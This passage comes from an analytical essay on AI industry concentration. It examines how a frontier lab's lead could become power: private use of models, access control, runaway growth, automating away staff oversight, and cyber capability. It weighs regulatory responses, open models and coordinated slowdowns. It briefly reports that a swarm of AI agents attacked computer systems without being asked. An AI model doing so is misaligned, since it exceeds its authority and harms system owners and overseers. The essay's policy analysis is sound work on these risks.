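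That gives the consulting firms some protection, as long as clients value independent advice. The laboratories' engineers get new models early, but rivals are only about two months apart, so that head start might end before a typical consulting project does.

### What made an edge last

In high-frequency trading, a lead lasted when a firm owned what made it fast and the exchange rewarded only the fastest. No piece of equipment kept a firm ahead for long, so leading firms had to keep replacing it. They could afford to because the profit at stake didn't shrink as everyone got faster. In investing more generally, an advantage lasted as long as it stayed private. Bridgewater's advantage from its labels could outlast a model's lead, since competitors can't buy the labels.

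In consulting, firms' reputations and client relationships lasted longer than differences in the quality of their work, because clients saw too few results to tell firms apart. AI may shrink those differences further without changing reputations much. An established firm can therefore keep its lead even if its model is no better than its competitors'.

A developer that sells its model to everyone gets neither kind of protection. Some customers, such as attackers and defenders looking for the same software flaw, do compete in something like a speed race and would pay a lot to get a better model first. Most customers are more like the consulting firm, and for them a lead of a month or two is hard to see.

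## When would market concentration become concentrated power?

Even without large profits, a company could impose decisions on people who have no practical alternative. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which the world economy has grown by 10% a year and four AI companies, each with $10 trillion in annual revenue, have automated about 6% of it. Competition holds their profits to about 1% of revenue, roughly the margin of American grocery shops, so each earns $100 billion a year. That is a smaller share of world output than Google's profits are today, but Goldstein and Salib still call these companies immensely powerful.

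The essay doesn't explain where the power would come from, but each company would be doing about 1.5% of the world's paid work. If one of them threatened to stop serving a country, its power would depend on how quickly the other three could take over. Shoppers can easily switch to another grocery shop, but a tax office run by one company's agents might need months to change providers.

A company can also have a dangerous capability and modest sales, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3. Zhipu published the model's parameters, so anyone with the right hardware can use the model to hack. That may be dangerous, but it gives Zhipu little power over anyone. If Zhipu had kept the model secret and rivals had had nothing like it, Zhipu would have held far more power without earning more revenue.

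A better model could lead to power in at least five ways:

| Route | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Keeping the best model for private use | Using it is worth more than selling it, and rivals are slow to match it |
| Deciding who gets access | People badly need it, and nothing else will do |
| Outgrowing everyone else | Growth speeds up with size, and others can't copy or share the gains |
| Replacing the developer's own staff | AI does most of the work, and nobody outside checks it |
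| Gaining cyber, military or political strength | The lead is decisive in a conflict, or one company reaches most of the public |

### Keeping the best model

AI developers usually make more money by selling access to their models than by keeping them secret. Citadel Securities, one of the most successful trading firms, earned about $5 billion a quarter in 2026. An AI developer that took over its entire business would make less than a third of the $17 billion that Anthropic's customers paid in the third quarter.

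Research is the main exception. Anthropic spends about four times as much on computing for research and development as on serving customers, so Anthropic itself may be the most valuable user of its newest model. The company's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research and Patel's proposed 90-day rule are both meant to limit this advantage.

Besides Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol, developers held back other models from the general public in 2026. In November, Amodei said Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

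The developers cited safety or security for these restrictions, and some of the models went to people who protect others. But a developer gets the same exclusive use of a model whether it withholds the model for safety or for advantage, and outsiders would struggle to tell its motive. The 2026 cases show that a developer can hold back its best model for months, but they contain no evidence that a developer used such a model to gain power over anyone.

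### Deciding who gets access

How much a supplier can hurt someone by refusing access depends on the next best alternative. In the earlier contest between two law firms, with r set to 1, a firm loses about 9% of its expected profit if only its rival has access to a model that is 10% more effective. The loss is 56% if the model is twice as effective and 84% if it is four times as effective. A small lead therefore gives the supplier little control over most customers.

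The power also ends when a rival offers a similar capability, as Moonshot did in hacking about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Five months may not matter much to a translation agency, but a hospital could suffer a great deal if attackers had the better model for that long.

Governments may end up making these decisions instead of companies. When the US government approved customers for GPT-5.6 Sol, it gained a say over which firms could use the best tools, and it could use the same arrangement to reward allies or punish critics. Garicano and Saa-Requejo worry about this for countries without a leading laboratory. The two outcomes they most want to insure against are access to frontier models being "rationed or weaponised" and a single supplier locking in the market.

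### Outgrowing everyone else

An economy that is ahead normally keeps the same proportional lead if its rivals grow at the same rate. If one AI-run economy is twice as large as another and both double every year, the first will still be twice as large three years later.

The result changes if growth speeds up with size, just as a six-month lead in AI research widens when progress accelerates. A larger economy might build more AI researchers, robots and factories, which would make its next doubling easier. If one economy starts at twice the size of another, each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, and the smaller economy's next doubling takes a year, the larger economy will be 3.5 times the size of the smaller after two years and nearly nine times after three.

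Getting from this arithmetic to a dominant company is much harder. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion, or about 0.06% of the world's output of around $110 trillion. If the rest of the world grew by 3% a year, Anthropic would need about 32 years at 30% annual growth to match its output, or 11 years if revenue doubled every year. At the 50% quarterly growth that Pejic reports, it would take less than five years. But a company can't sell the world more than its customers can afford. To outgrow them, it would have to stop relying on sales and make most goods itself, which requires land, energy, factories and permission from governments.

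It would also have to keep the gains. When AI companies compete for sales, much of the value goes to customers, who can then grow too. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario, each company has only $100 billion of profit to reinvest, or about 0.015% of world output. Outgrowing the world therefore requires both accelerating growth and a lead that rivals can't copy, and so far rivals have copied the leaders within months.

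A country could more plausibly turn market concentration into concentrated power than a company could, because it already has land, factories and an army. If most of the world's AI research and chips were in one country, its government could tax the gains or take control of the companies that made them.

### Replacing the developer's own staff

Automation could also concentrate power within a company, even without rapid growth or any intention to seize control. Many people currently work on each major model, and any of them can object to a decision, resign or talk to a journalist. If AI does the work faster and more cheaply, a company that keeps people in every step may fall behind its competitors. A company could therefore gradually stop involving its employees in important decisions, even if they keep their jobs.

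A chief executive who wanted the company's models to favour certain interests would then need to persuade or deceive far fewer people. Customers might include government departments and newspapers, so a hidden bias could spread widely. An automated company would also be easier to seize, since whoever took it over would not need the cooperation of thousands of engineers.

This has not happened yet. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August 2026, so people still led most of it. Employees also still act together in public. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 people at the leading laboratories, some of them senior executives, had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary.

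Automation could improve oversight if companies used it that way. A company with plenty of capable automated researchers could assign some to check the others' work, and people might move into supervising roles. Whether that limits the chief executive depends on who receives the reports, because an AI auditor that reports only to the chief executive doesn't replace a whistleblower.

### When a small gain is decisive

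A modest improvement matters most on all-or-nothing tasks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with safeguards off, both models succeeded in every completed run of its hardest hacking test, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An attacker who gets most of the way into a network usually gains very little, so a general improvement that a consulting client would hardly notice can take an attacker from always failing to always succeeding.

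Breaking into a network does not by itself give an attacker control over the people who depend on it. Defenders may have the same model, and giving it to them first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, reduces the attacker's advantage. A company that attacked others would also be committing crimes and could face prosecution. Hacking is therefore a more plausible route to power for a government, which can legally hack its opponents under its own laws. Military power also requires weapons, and a model that plans better attacks is of limited use without them.

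Political influence depends less on having the best model. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) warns that concentration may give a few companies outsized influence over what people read and hear, in addition to the political influence that wealth buys. Influence over what people read and hear depends more on the number of users than on capability. OpenAI has less revenue than Anthropic, but it may reach more voters because ChatGPT has almost a billion users.

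### What limits the leader

The main protection at present is that several laboratories are nearly equal. A customer refused by one can go to another whose model is at most about two months behind. This protection fails if all the laboratories refuse the same customer, perhaps because a government tells them to, or if one pulls far ahead.

Open-weight models protect people in a different way, since no company can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. AISI found that these models were getting closer to the frontier in hacking, but warned that this didn't predict whether they would match the latest jumps. Moonshot's later result suggests that they can match at least some of those jumps. Open-weight models still don't help against a capability that only the newest closed model has.

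Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that openly shared software can be relied on to restore competition. They point out that Google used open-source Android to extend its own business, and that phone buyers still have only two practical choices of operating system. Meta similarly benefits from PyTorch, its free software for building AI models, because it can easily use what outside researchers build with PyTorch. The argument fits American companies that give away software to support other products better than it fits Chinese developers, whose models compete directly with those of the American leaders.

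Chip suppliers can limit the laboratories too, but they are even more concentrated. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a projection that AI chips will use 90% of TSMC's advanced N3 capacity in 2027. They argue that TSMC and Nvidia are rationing supplies instead of raising prices as far as they could, to help the market grow. Suppliers that ration chips can influence which developers compete. Gahntz finds that chip and computing providers do well in all four of his scenarios for the AI market, including those in which models become cheap and interchangeable. A more competitive market for models may therefore move power to the suppliers instead of spreading it widely.

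### Regulating prices and access

Narechania and Sitaraman propose treating parts of the AI industry like railways or telephone networks. A regulator could require companies to serve everyone on similar terms, publish their prices and, in some cases, limit those prices to what gives investors a reasonable return. It could also stop a company from operating in two related markets. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that they couldn't favour their own shipments. For AI, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest separating cloud computing from the businesses that depend on it. Such a ban is easier to enforce than a duty to treat rivals fairly, because the regulator only has to check which businesses a company owns.

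They want governments to act early, arguing that waiting would give AI companies time to entrench themselves in the economy and politics, and that the industry's basic structure is already stable enough to regulate. The claim about stability is more convincing for chips and cloud computing than for models, where Anthropic went from a small share of business spending to the largest share within about two years.

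Goldstein and Salib think price regulation would be a disaster for AI because a regulator would have to decide what quality to require, and even experts disagree about which research will work. Companies find out by making many large bets, most of which fail. Prices also change too quickly for a regulator to set them well. In 2025, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model and $1.25 for GPT-5, its more capable successor. A price cap based on o3's cost would have been far too high for GPT-5.

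Price caps would also do little about most routes to power. A company with regulated prices could still keep its newest model for itself. A duty to serve everyone would address refusals to serve more directly, but it could prevent a developer from withholding a dangerous model. The rule would need a safety exception, and somebody would have to decide whether developers were using it honestly. Separating cloud companies from model developers could also weaken competition, since Google, one of the three leading developers, funds its models partly from its other businesses.

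### Doing nothing for now

Goldstein and Salib suggest doing "nothing, at least for now" about a possible AI monopoly. They expect innovation to peak at a moderate level of competition, as Aghion and colleagues found among British companies, and think the AI market may be close to that point.

They are also sceptical of a government-run competitor, unless it pursued a goal that private companies would neglect. A public laboratory would have to compete for the same researchers and chips, and its money might mostly replace private investment. They see no point for now in sharing the companies' profits with users, as Narechania and Sitaraman propose, because the companies spend everything they earn, and more, on research.

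Goldstein and Salib's case is much stronger on prices than on power. If a cheaper equivalent arrives after six months, customers won't be overcharged for long, but that doesn't protect someone whose systems are attacked in the second month. Goldstein and Salib accept much of this. They want governments to regulate serious risks from AI and have more say in AI companies' decisions, and argue only that rules designed for monopolies are the wrong tool.

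### A shared open model

Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that Europe and other middle powers jointly fund an open-weight model that stays one or two steps behind the frontier, as a form of insurance. The participating countries would still have a capable alternative if the leading developers restricted access or locked in customers. If frontier models remained cheap and widely available, the shared model would be ordinary infrastructure.

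Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that the plan is affordable because it aims to follow the leading developers. American private investment in AI was $286 billion in 2025 and China's was $12.4 billion, yet Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders. This comparison probably makes the plan look more affordable than it is, because it leaves out Chinese state funding, and Chinese developers have years of experience and may have relied heavily on distillation. Garicano and Saa-Requejo acknowledge that Meta and xAI have struggled to keep up despite almost unlimited resources.

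Two readers of their essay raised objections. One, who had co-written an earlier proposal for a "CERN for AI", a joint public laboratory modelled on the European physics centre, thought Europe should build more computing capacity. He cited CAISI's tests of DeepSeek as evidence that open models were falling further behind, but later tests of hacking ability weaken that claim, since they put the best open models closer to the frontier. The other asked why Europe should enter a competition that the essay predicts will be unprofitable, when it could support companies that buy from the competing laboratories. That would be cheaper, but those companies would be vulnerable if the laboratories stopped selling to them.

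The shared model would reduce the power to refuse access. It would do little about a capability that only the leader has, and it would still run on chips from the same few suppliers. Publishing its weights would also give attackers a tool that nobody could take back. Under an earlier blueprint, the model would have been closed as it became more capable, whereas Garicano and Saa-Requejo would keep it open by default.

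### Slowing down together

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to include authoritarian governments.

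Coordination could reduce the pressure that drives companies to automate research and cut out their own staff. But competitors that agree to hold back a better product look a lot like a cartel. American law bans some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, whatever their purpose. It judges others by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. Lawfare considers a coordinated pause the most acute form of this problem, and quotes a leading company that expects to slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably do the same.

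An earlier Lawfare article suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could say in advance that they would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. Congress could go further and protect certain kinds of cooperation from lawsuits. Such guidance would help companies share research findings, but it might not be enough for an agreement to delay products.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed new rules for the race. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

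Whether a slowdown would help the leaders depends on who has to join. If only the three leading companies stopped for four months, open-weight developers that kept up their pace could catch up. If an agreement bound every developer, it could preserve the current ranking. An agreement that limited how fast companies automate research, but left them free to compete on price and products, would do less to protect the leader's sales.

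In his second essay, Amodei proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, testing, outside evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He acknowledges a conflict in Anthropic's strategy, because leading the field makes it easier to persuade others to adopt safer practices but also speeds up the whole field. He says careful choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

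### Are fewer laboratories easier to oversee?

Governments can supervise a few companies more easily than dozens. Amodei wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like that of employees, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Finding enough experts for three or four laboratories is possible, but it would be far harder for the 47 language model developers the OECD has counted. An agreement to slow down would also be easier to negotiate and check among a few companies.

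Having fewer frontier laboratories could also mean fewer accidents. If each had an independent 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 6% with three laboratories and 18% with ten. Laboratories with fewer competitors might also feel less pressure to cut corners.

But each remaining laboratory would have more power. A government that relied on two companies for its cyber defence, and for most of what it knew about AI, would find it hard to punish either. A company's customers and employees would also have fewer places to go if they disagreed with it. The case for few laboratories is therefore strongest if accidents are the main danger, and the case for several is strongest if the main danger is someone abusing the power AI gives them. Outside evaluators could help with both dangers if they can see how a company uses its unreleased models as well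 as how it trains them.
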